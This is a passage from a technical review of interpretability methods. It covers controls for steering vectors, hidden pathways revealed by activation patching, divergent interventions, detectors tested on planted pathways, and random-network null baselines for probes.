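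Part of a steering vector can also work against the rest. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, estimated how sharply the output responds to small changes along each direction and picked the 15 most sensitive directions. They then steered with only the part of the difference-of-means vector that lay along those 15. This part makes up 1–5% of the vector's squared length. In all 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, it pushed the first token of the reply the wrong way on more than half of the inputs. The share ranged from 53%, which is close to chance, to 100% for refusals in Llama-3.1-8B at all three layers.

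### Keeping to directions the output responds to

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a formula for why some pushes work and others don't. They measure a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it. Let r be 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others, let p be the model's current probabilities, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the token scores. For a small push v,

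change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

with the standard deviations σ and the correlation weighted by p.

The first factor, capacity, is how much the push moves the scores overall. The second, responsiveness, depends only on the text so far. If the concept's tokens have total probability P, then σ(r) = √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.5 when P is 0.5 but only about 0.03 when P is 0.001. So it is hard to steer a model into saying something that the context makes very unlikely. The third factor, alignment, runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the push suppresses the concept.

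Across 50 concepts and four models, low capacity cut the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. The output was sensitive mainly to a few dozen directions, around 1% of the stream's dimensions, and these directions varied with the text. The direction that best promoted a concept in one text usually had little in common with the best direction for that concept in another. A single "calm direction" is therefore an average over many contexts and is likely to work better in some than in others.

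Shafran and Geva used this to build what they call causal probes. For each concept, they found the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive on average and trained the probe to stay within them. The median steering score rose by between 17% (Llama) and 118% (Gemma), while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes evidently rely partly on information that barely affects the output. The causal probes often did about as well as the difference of means, so the method mostly corrects a weakness of ordinary probes.

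This result is hard to reconcile with the previous one. The main term in Azizi and colleagues' sensitivity measure is essentially the matrix that Shafran and Geva use, yet Azizi and colleagues remove the most sensitive directions, while Shafran and Geva train a probe inside them. Training can set the probe's sign and its mixture of directions, whereas Azizi and colleagues take whatever part of the mean difference falls in the sensitive subspace. They also used 15 directions instead of 128, estimated from 12 prompts and a single target token per task. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. Both studies support the claim that pushes along sensitive directions have large effects, though not necessarily the intended ones.

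### The controls

The correctness direction of Cho and colleagues is a useful case because they steered six models with two controls each. They found the direction on 200 questions and tested it on the other 617, with strengths from −5 to +5 in units of 5% of the average activation norm. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 0.56 without steering, 0.61 at −5 and 0.52 at +5. From −5 to +5 it fell by 9.1 percentage points, or about 56 of the 617 questions. The table gives this fall in percentage points.

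| Model | Learned direction | Random direction | Orthogonal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

Using a random direction of equal size as a control tests whether any change of that size would have had the same effect. For the two Qwen models, it clearly would not. For Gemma, both controls changed the error rate by more than the learned direction did, but with the opposite sign. Cho and colleagues report a specificity of 7.3 points for Gemma, which is the learned direction's effect (2.8) minus the control's (−4.5), so most of it comes from the control. A study needs many random directions to show how much such effects vary.

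Steering along a direction orthogonal to the learned one leaves the reading along the learned direction unchanged. An orthogonal control adds little to a random one, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is already almost orthogonal to the learned one. In Qwen2-7B, which has 3,584 coordinates, the typical cosine between them is about 1/√3,584, or 0.017. Cho and colleagues made their orthogonal control by removing from the random direction its small component along the learned one, which leaves nearly the same vector. The results for the two controls differ by 0.4 to 1.4 points, which gives a rough idea of the measurement noise. A harder test would remove from the calm direction whatever it shares with a related concept, such as politeness, and check whether the rest still makes replies calmer.

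Steering towards the opposite concept should have the opposite effect. If steering towards calm and steering towards agitation both make replies shorter, the shortening is not specific to calm. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used a version of this control, testing each pair of conflicting instructions in both arrangements by swapping which one was in the system prompt. A direction that represents obedience to the system prompt should raise compliance in both arrangements. It did so for two of the four conflicts. In the other two, JSON against plain text and past against present tense, compliance reached 0.85 and 0.95 in one arrangement and stayed at the floor in the other. They interpret this as a limit on what the direction can do, but a direction that favoured one format and one tense would give the same pattern.

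Testing an intervention on unrelated tasks shows whether its effect is limited to tasks that involve the concept. Steering can fail this test even when the text remains fluent. In Llama-3.1-8B, strengthening a feature related to descriptions of AI capabilities put that vocabulary into 50–80% of replies about tomato soup, car engines and flat tyres, and most of those replies were still fluent.

A dose-response curve shows the effect of steering at many strengths. The error rate in Qwen2-7B changed steadily across the range, and chance is less likely to produce a steady trend than a single difference. But general damage to the model also grows with strength, so interpreting the curve requires measures of coherence and unrelated behaviour.

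Coherence matters because broken text can score well. One setting in the instruction study seemed to double compliance, to 0.276, while 98.3% of the replies were repetition loops. That is why the team counted only intelligible replies. AxBench, the steering benchmark that Jørgensen and Hansen use, has a language model rate each text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and combines the three ratings by their harmonic mean:

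score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

If any of the three ratings is zero, the overall score is zero, whereas an ordinary average of 2, 2 and 0 would be 1.33.

The measure of the target behaviour needs checking too. Cho and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the correct reference answers than with the incorrect ones. This rule agreed poorly with a language model's judgement when they compared the two on 300 free-form answers. Some of the 9.1 points could therefore come from a change in wording.

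### The steering-grid study

Researchers usually check an SAE feature's label by steering with that feature alone at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this tests only one cell of a larger grid. They varied the strength and added either one feature, three features together, or a random direction that distorts the activations equally. Their main model was Qwen3-1.7B, which they steered at layer 20 with strengths from −1,000 to 1,000. The average activation norm at that layer was 1,577.

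They studied how small chat models each default to a narrow vocabulary when asked introspective questions, such as what fascinates them. Qwen's vocabulary is about consciousness, existence and reality. One feature linked to this habit had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because the texts that activated it most tended to open with statements that the model has no personal thoughts or emotions. The table shows the results of steering with this feature on questions about the model's identity, with 96 replies at each strength.

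| Strength | Replies with a disclaimer | Flagged by the standard detector | Word variety (unsteered = 1) | Intact replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

If the feature produced disclaimers, strengthening it should not make them rarer. At +500 the model instead wrote like a contemplative philosopher, with lines about pondering the nature of thought. But most of this text was damaged, and only 12 of the 96 replies counted as intact (last two columns). A reply counts as intact if it repeats no five-word sequence and its word variety is at least 0.60. Word variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, relative to unsteered replies.

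The standard detector missed nearly all of this. It flags a reply only if the reply is under 20 characters long, repeats one word six times in a row or repeats one character 21 times in a row, so text that keeps recycling whole phrases passes. Another common check measures how hard the text is for the unsteered model to predict. Here it rates a real change of voice as worse than recycled phrases, because the phrases are easy to predict. The score was 6.8 times the baseline for the philosopher's text, but only 1.3 times for another feature, whose output had collapsed into words separated by commas.

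Another feature raised the philosophical vocabulary steadily from 0% of replies to nearly all of them, as expected from its label. With a second, the vocabulary rose and then dropped to 1.4%, but the drop is weak evidence of a switch because the detector flagged 88.9% of the replies at that point as broken. The cleanest change of voice came from weakening a similar disclaimer feature in Gemma-2-2B. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of replies, and replies that speak as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, with word variety at 0.98 of the baseline. A pre-registered screen of 50 Qwen features found no other clean case.

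It is unclear how badly this undermines the original label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had language models relabel the Qwen feature from the texts that activate it most. Both new labels were about introspective reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers. Under that description, a contemplative voice at higher steering strength is a stronger form of the same behaviour, and the problem is the original label rather than the practice of labelling features from such texts.

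Subtracting the disclaimer feature, a philosophy of mind feature or a wonder feature on its own at strength 500 left recipes and repair instructions intact. Subtracting all three together produced nonsense laid out like a recipe, under headings such as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the other features can compensate when one is removed, but that the three are jointly necessary.

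Adding three nearly perpendicular directions changes the activations by a longer vector than adding one, here 1.91 times as long. Fair comparisons therefore need conditions that distort the activations about as much, and the experiments included several. A detector counted text as "placeholder" if it contained invented capital-letter codes in brackets or "Vc." followed by a number.

| Condition | Placeholder text | Flagged by the standard detector | Word variety |
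|---|---|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| The philosophy feature alone, double strength | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five unrelated sets of three features | 0 of 360 | 8.3–54.2% | 0.30–1.17 |

The gap between 7 of 72 for the three features and 6 of 2,400 for the random directions is far too large to be chance. It holds on the soup recipe alone, where the counts were 4 of 12 and 2 of 400. Most of the six random cases were also false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". But the standard detector flagged the random directions twice as often as the three features, so the comparison is about the kind of damage rather than how often it occurs. The detector with the "Vc." rule also suits the three-feature condition better than the others, because that rule matches an oddity of the three-feature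 outputs.

In the other models, the standard detector does separate features from random directions for at least one of the two interventions, strengthening or subtracting. Strengthening three features together in Gemma broke 58.3% of the unrelated replies, compared with 1.7% for random directions of matched size. In Llama, subtracting three features together broke 20.8%, and random directions broke none. But subtracting a single feature at matched size broke 12.5% and reduced word variety just as much, so the size of the change seems to explain most of the added effect of subtracting three features.

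The joint result is only suggestive evidence of hidden redundancy, because subtracting 500 is not ablation. The philosophy feature was on average about 12 units more active on introspective replies than on recipes and repair instructions. If the SAE's directions have a length of about one, as they usually do, subtracting 500 removes roughly forty times that difference. The researchers also chose all three features because they were more active on introspective text than on the unrelated tasks. Damage to a soup recipe therefore doesn't show that the model normally uses these features to write recipes. Projecting out all three together, and then each alone, would test for redundancy more directly.

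### Why random directions are not inert

A random direction is a poor placebo because adding it changes the computation in at least two ways. First, it lengthens the activations. At the matched strength in Qwen, they became 1.58 times as long, so after the next layer rescales the stream, its original contents are at 1/1.58, or about 63%, of their usual strength. Second, a random direction overlaps a little with the directions that affect the output. If the output responds mainly to 1% of the dimensions, about √0.01, or a tenth, of the random vector's length falls within them.

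Shafran and Geva found that steering, at strengths that keep the text fluent, mostly shifts probability among tokens that were already likely. Even weak steering can therefore change the output when the top options are nearly tied. Random directions follow the same pattern, so the right baseline for a learned direction is the spread of effects from many random ones, not zero.

Yet random directions are also too weak a control. A difference-of-means direction has about 90% more capacity than a random direction of the same length, so it will tend to change the output more even if its label is wrong. The five unrelated sets of features in the steering-grid study are a better control, as is the direction of another real concept, because both carry content that the later layers respond to.

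### What a well-controlled result leaves open

A direction for calm that passes all these controls on held-out prompts might still represent something that usually goes with calm, such as a slow pace, or work through a hidden pathway. The result also covers only the operating points tested. It doesn't establish whether the direction mediates the model's ordinary behavior, because steering bypasses whatever normally sets the reading along that direction.

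In the instruction study, steering raised compliance fourfold and a probe could decode the outcome almost perfectly, but neither result shows that the model uses this direction to resolve conflicts between system and user instructions. One test would be to ablate the direction on prompts where Llama follows the system prompt and see whether it follows the user instead. Another would be to patch the direction's value from those prompts into prompts where Llama follows the user. The steering direction is an average of four probes, each trained on a different conflict, so it may work by changing several separate formatting and wording tendencies at once. In that case, the model could pass every steering test without having a single representation of whose instructions to follow.

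## Can an intervention work through a route the model does not normally use?

A hidden pathway is a part of a network that is inactive on normal inputs but affects the output under an intervention. Suppose patching a calm direction makes a reply calmer through a hidden pathway. The experiment still supports a claim of control, but it is poor evidence of mediation, because the network never uses that pathway when it processes soothing text. The reply looks the same whether the effect runs through a hidden pathway or a normal one, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell which was used.

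### A network with three hidden units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens in a network small enough to work out by hand. The network multiplies a number x by the input weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden units, then takes their dot product with the output weights (0, 2, 1):

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

The network copies its input x to the output through the third unit alone. The first unit also holds x, but its output weight is zero, so it is disconnected. The second unit has an output weight of 2 but is zero for every input, and Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

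Now run the network on x = 1 and patch in a value from the run on x = 5, using the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. This direction mixes the disconnected unit with the dormant one and leaves out the third. The two runs have readings of 1/√2 and 5/√2 along v, so the patch adds 4/√2 times v:

(1, 0, 1) + (4/√2)·(1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

output = 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

| What the experimenter patches | Hidden units | Output |
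|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along v changes the output as much as patching the third unit does, because the first unit differs between the two inputs and the second affects the output. The patched value along v is 5/√2, the same value the network produces on x = 5, so the patch meets the matching requirement from the roundworm test. Only the combination of unit values is abnormal, because no input sets the second unit to 2.

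### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such a direction in GPT-2 Small. Each test sentence names two people, such as Mary and John, then repeats one name, as in "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with the other name, "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The layer 8 MLP lies between the two groups and seemed to contribute almost nothing.

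They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the output the experimenter wants. They trained one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and another in the MLP's 3,072 hidden activations. The MLP's output matrix maps those activations to the 768 dimensions of the stream, so it maps a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. Any direction in the hidden activations is therefore the sum of a part that the matrix maps to zero and a part that affects its output.

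This split gives two tests for a hidden pathway. The first patches only along the part that is read. If the effect survives, the direction probably doesn't depend on a hidden pathway. The second compares how much real inputs differ along each part. If there is a hidden pathway, they differ mostly along the ignored part. Later components together read the whole stream, so for the stream direction the team used the 192 dimensions that three name-copying heads read as the part that is read.

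The table shows how much each patch reduced the gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect names. At 100%, the two scores are equal.

| What the experimenters patched | Fall in the gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that is read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
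| Only the part that is read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the ignored part of each direction eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the stream direction's. Real sentences also differed more along the ignored part of the MLP direction than along the rest.

Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in any MLP that sits between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP's hidden activations will usually separate the two kinds of input along some of the ignored dimensions, and some other direction will write to the stream feature that later components read. Neither condition requires the MLP to have learned anything about the task. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. They therefore recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking more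 than the final output.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion", the test and the evidence.

They argue that real activations vary along directions that don't affect the next layer, so a faithful direction can also have a component that doesn't affect it. Their example is the third unit of the small network, (0, 0, 1). It is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching with the second vector alone gives 20% of the full effect, so the one direction that everybody considers faithful seems to fail.

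This figure depends on leaving the second vector at its length of about 0.45. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length one, and rescaling the vector to that length makes the effect 100%. A footnote in the reply wrongly states that rescaling would make the failure worse. But the test still doesn't work in this network, because v now passes too. The output reads only one direction in the hidden space, so the readable part of every vector points the same way. In GPT-2 the matrix reads 768 directions, and the test can distinguish between them.

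The small network also has a second description. Measured along v, along (−1, 1, 0)/√2 and along the third unit, its computation is

output = x − x + x

On this description, v carries a real copy of x, which another copy normally cancels. Wu and colleagues regard this as an equally valid account of the network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice of description is arbitrary in the toy case. They reply that in GPT-2 the same change would mix MLP activations with the residual stream, although MLPs and attention heads seem to have different functions. They also find it implausible that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in every MLP between two communicating components. They admit that they have no definition of the true mechanism that would settle the matter.

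Wu and colleagues consider a patch that flips 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. They correctly note that the gap measure can fall by half when a probability moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 started far from such a near-tie, favouring the correct name by about 33 to 1. A 46.7% fall in the gap measure lowers those odds to roughly 6 or 7 to 1. A single component with that much influence would matter in a circuit where the effects of several components add up.

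Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had also found directions in GPT-2 XL that changed the facts the model stated, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the training may only have found a direction that produces that answer. The conference version of their paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), reports that the effect is strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply.

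The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they flipped about 70% of answers through the residual stream and 4% through the MLP, close to the original results. They also accept that such directions will be common. Neither side would cite the MLP direction as evidence that GPT-2 normally handles name order in that layer. They still disagree about whether two cancelling signals count as part of a mechanism, an instance of the wider problem that several explanations can fit the same network.

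### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the GPT-2 results, the learned MLP direction had a large effect while the whole MLP activation, which contains it, had almost none. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain such cases with a simple sum. If one splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, approximately, to the effect of patching the whole. In the three-unit network, which is linear, the sum is exact:

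+4 (along v) − 4 (along (−1, 1, 0)/√2) + 4 (third unit) = +4 (whole state)

Changing part of an activation can therefore have a larger effect than changing all of it only if changing the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In GPT-2's MLP, the rest must have moved the output back by about 55 percentage points. Even the residual stream direction, which was the successful case, had an effect 17 points larger than that of the whole stream.

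Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to the way DAS is usually trained, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. For movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training target, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input. This held across fourteen models.

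At most sites deeper in the networks, the usual training produced larger effects than the whole-state patch. It also produced effects at sites where the whole-state patch had no significant effect, mostly by changing where later attention heads attended. The models were unmodified, so the problem also occurs outside constructed examples.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

The activation (3, 2, 1) is divergent, meaning no natural input produces it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) ask when divergence matters in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Divergence is hard to avoid. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 from the centre and so outside the disc.

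In tests on real language models, adding a mean difference, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and applying a variant of DAS all produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than two natural samples differed from each other.

A divergence v is harmless, for most claims about a later computation ψ, if it makes no difference to that computation on any natural activation x:

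ψ(x + v) = ψ(x)

An intervention is pernicious if it activates a pathway the model does not normally use, or if it changes behaviour in contexts the experiment didn't include. Whether it counts as pernicious depends on the claim being made. An experimenter who only wants to control the output may not care which pathway produced it, while a change that doesn't affect the final output can still mislead someone studying the intermediate layers.

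Grant and colleagues use a small example to show that adding a mean difference, the most common kind of concept direction, can work through a route the model does not normally use. In the example, the outputs of three ReLU units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two typical activations, and the experimenter adds the mean difference to both of class B's.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
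|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B + difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B + difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The model now classifies both B inputs as A. The first changes class through unit 3, which never fires on natural inputs, and the second through unit 1, which normally signals class A. The same direction at the same strength can therefore work through the normal route on some texts and a normally inactive one on others.

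Grant and colleagues propose moving the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations and checking whether the effect survives. Here the effect disappears, which they take to confirm a hidden pathway. But the nearest mixture is the average of the two A activations, which scores 0. The second B input would therefore also fail the check, even though its effect ran through a normal unit.

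In an extended version of the example, the first altered input still gives class A, but a further input of 0.9 from elsewhere in the network changes the output to class C, which it would not do for any natural activation. A steering vector that passes every test on one set of prompts could fail in this way on another.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues train the intervention to stay close to natural activations. For each patched activation, they average natural activations that have the intended values and penalise its distance from that average. In a DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In artificial data, directions trained with the penalty alone also transferred better to classes they had not been trained on. The method reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues say they have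 no general way to tell the two apart.

### Planting pathways to test the detectors

Scoring a detector requires knowing which interventions worked for the wrong reason. To make this known, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four pretrained models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each added unit fires only if the activation along some direction exceeds its highest value on the benchmark prompts. Without an intervention, the units are therefore inactive on those prompts, and the model makes the same decisions as it did before they were added. After an intervention, Liu and Chen switch the pathways off. If a successful intervention then loses its effect, it was a wrong-mechanism success.

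The models had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, or the right pronoun for words such as "king". The simplest design plants new units. Two others drive existing neurons beyond their usual range. The hardest spreads the effect over 128 neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual.

One obvious way to detect such interventions is to measure how far the altered activation is from natural ones. In a small artificial network, a threshold that caught 90% of the pernicious cases also flagged 93–100% of the harmless ones, because distance doesn't depend on whether later layers use the change. In the language models, distance did worse than chance on the pronoun task, with AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46, because interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest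 that a small change can flip the decision through a planted pathway, while the normal route often needs a larger one. They chose how strongly the planted units act, so the size of this reversal may differ for naturally occurring pathways.

Their own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at later layers instead. For each later MLP neuron, it uses the range of activations on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. It then repeats the intervention with every neuron held within its range:

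HPC = (margin before − margin after) / typical natural margin

The margin is the gap between the scores of the chosen answer and the alternative, and negative results count as zero. Suppose an intervention gives a margin of 3, holding the neurons in range reduces it to 1, and natural prompts typically give 4. HPC is then (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. A variant first moves each layer's activations towards nearby natural ones, which can expose unusual combinations. The table gives AUCs for successful interventions on the pronoun task in Pythia-6.9B.

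| Planted pathway | Distance | HPC | HPC variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| New units | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| One existing neuron per unit | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 64 existing neurons | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 128 neurons, all in range | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Across all models and both tasks, HPC scored 0.82 to 1.00 on the first three designs. These scores are partly built in, because holding a new unit in its natural range means holding it at zero, which is almost the same operation as switching it off to label the case. On the in-range design, which is the fairer test, even the variant scored close to chance on the pronoun task in GPT-2 (0.57) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.48).

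Training a direction for its effect makes an intervention more likely to work through a route the model does not normally use. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with one of the first three designs, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on planted pathways. On verb agreement in GPT-2, where the normal signal is strong, the share was at most about 7%. A penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut the pronoun share in GPT-2 from nearly 100% to under 5%, but also reduced the number of successes. The penalty helped less when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal. In models with the first three designs, DAS then succeeded less often on the pronoun task, but 92–100% of the remaining successes still depended mainly on planted pathways.

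The results are more reassuring in unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successes from ordinary patching, mean differences or DAS had an HPC above 1. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B when DAS had to avoid the main genuine directions. In that case, 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement had an HPC above 1. Because unmodified models have no planted pathways, nobody can confirm that these 49 used an abnormal route.

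The low rates don't rule out hidden pathways in general. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes from the first three designs but at most 2.6% from the in-range design. HPC also measures only MLP neurons at the final token, whereas Tanyel and Ayvaz found that abnormal effects in unmodified models ran mostly through attention. The scores can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853.

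### Checks for a feature study

A study of a calm direction could add several checks to the ordinary steering controls.

- **Patch the whole activation at the same site.** If swapping in the entire activation from a soothing text has less effect than swapping in the calm reading alone, other parts of the activation normally oppose the direction. The study should report both numbers. A weak whole-activation patch doesn't prove that the site is irrelevant, because the model may need information from another token position as well.
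- **Stay within the natural range.** The experimenter can limit steering so that the calm reading never exceeds what real calm texts produce, and see how much of the effect remains. The three-unit network shows why this is not enough, since its reading along v was normal and its second unit was not. Distance from natural activations is worth reporting as a description, though not as a verdict.
- **Remove what the next layer ignores.** This applies to directions inside an MLP. For the residual stream, the experimenter first has to find out which later components read the direction.
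- **Compare later layers with natural runs.** The experimenter records neuron activity and attention patterns on texts that lead to calm replies, then holds the steered run to the same ranges and patterns. If the reply stays calm, the effect doesn't depend on abnormal activity of those kinds. If it doesn't, the result is suggestive only, because later components may react to the restriction itself. HPC also assumes a choice between two answers, so a study of whole replies would need to adapt it.
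- **Plant a pathway.** A clean result means little unless the same check can find a pathway that the researchers put there, preferably one that keeps every neuron in range.
- **Vary the context.** Steering that works on advice requests should also run on code, arithmetic and long conversations, where an activation that looked harmless may change something else.

How much of this researchers need depends on how they found the direction. DAS searches for directions that change the output, including those that do so through a hidden pathway. Researchers compute a difference of means without using the output, so this method doesn't favor hidden pathways, but the example with three ReLU units shows that the resulting direction can still activate one by accident.

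## Would the method report a feature where none exists?

A method that finds directions everywhere will supply candidates for testing even in a network that has learned nothing. Brain imaging can produce similar false positives. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They divided the scanned volume into 8,064 voxels (small cubes) and tested each for a difference in signal between the photographs and rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 voxels passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity, while about eight would be expected to pass by chance. After standard corrections for the number of tests, none passed, even when the team relaxed the threshold to 0.25.

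Many researchers were leaving out that correction. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 brain-scan papers in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* had corrected for multiple tests, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session had. Bennett and colleagues also warn that correction doesn't help someone who picks voxels for their high correlation and then reports that same correlation.

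### A random BERT and film reviews

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result in a language model. The researchers gave random weights to BERT, a 2018 model often used for classifying text, and ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it. They averaged the activations over each sentence and, at each layer, correlated the main axes of variation with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at p < 0.05 without correction for multiple comparisons. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it was not trained on.

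The researchers expect correction to remove the individual correlations, as it did for the salmon. Probes can be a harder case, because their accuracy can be far above chance but no better than that of probes on a random network.

### The test against computational nulls

A computational null is a comparison network known to lack the claimed mechanism, such as the same architecture with random weights. The proposed test uses many such networks as the baseline in place of random guessing:

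1. Choose a score T for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out sentences.
2. Apply the method to the real network to get T_obs.
3. Make B null networks and repeat the whole method on each, including training a new probe.
4. Count the null networks that score at least T_obs, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe for calm has an accuracy of 0.84, and 3 of 100 random networks match or beat it. Then p = (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. The formula adds 1 to both numbers because it counts the real network along with the random ones. If the real network were no different from B random networks, it would have the top score with probability 1/(B + 1), which is also the smallest possible p. This minimum is about 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

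If the null networks have fully random weights, a random network would still pass this test about one time in twenty at a 5% threshold, and more often if someone tested every layer separately. The paper's claim that no dead-salmon result can survive the test with such null networks is therefore a little too strong.

The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 null networks each. On sentiment, tested with 1,000 review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The later layers did show a rising advantage, so this doesn't mean BERT learned nothing about sentiment. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline.

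The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160M, a small open model. The null networks kept the trained embeddings, the initial vectors for each token, but had random weights in all the layers above. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than probes on the random ones at first, and clearly better by the final layers. Much of the location information the probes found in the model was therefore already in the embeddings of the place names.

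### Is a signal in a random network false?

The comparison with the salmon is unfair in one respect. A dead salmon's brain contains no information about the photographs, but a random BERT contains plenty about the sentence. It gives each token its own vector, so "dreadful" and "delightful" look different, and the average over a sentence is a scrambled word count. Random layers don't necessarily destroy this information. If a layer multiplies the activation h by an invertible random matrix W, a probe can undo the scrambling:

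w′·(Wh) = w·h, where w′ = (W⁻¹)ᵀw

The residual stream also carries the original token vector past every layer. The probe's success therefore shows that sentiment is readable, but not that the network has learned to represent it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this point for parts of speech and treats the trained model's gain over the random one as the quantity of interest. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recorded brain responses, likewise uses random-weight models as a reference for what training adds beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout.

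But the comparison measures only how much easier training made the information to read, so a small gain doesn't show that the trained model ignores it. Grammatical number is often obvious from the word itself, as in "dogs", so a probe may read it almost as well in a random network as in a trained one. The trained model can still use it to choose between "run" and "runs".

Comparing the trained model with a random network is more informative when a probe can't read the target from the tokens alone. For calm, the test stories could describe a character who hears bad news and quietly finishes the washing-up, without using words such as "calm" or "relaxed". A probe on the random network should do poorly on these stories, so success on the trained model would be better evidence that the probe detects something the model learned.

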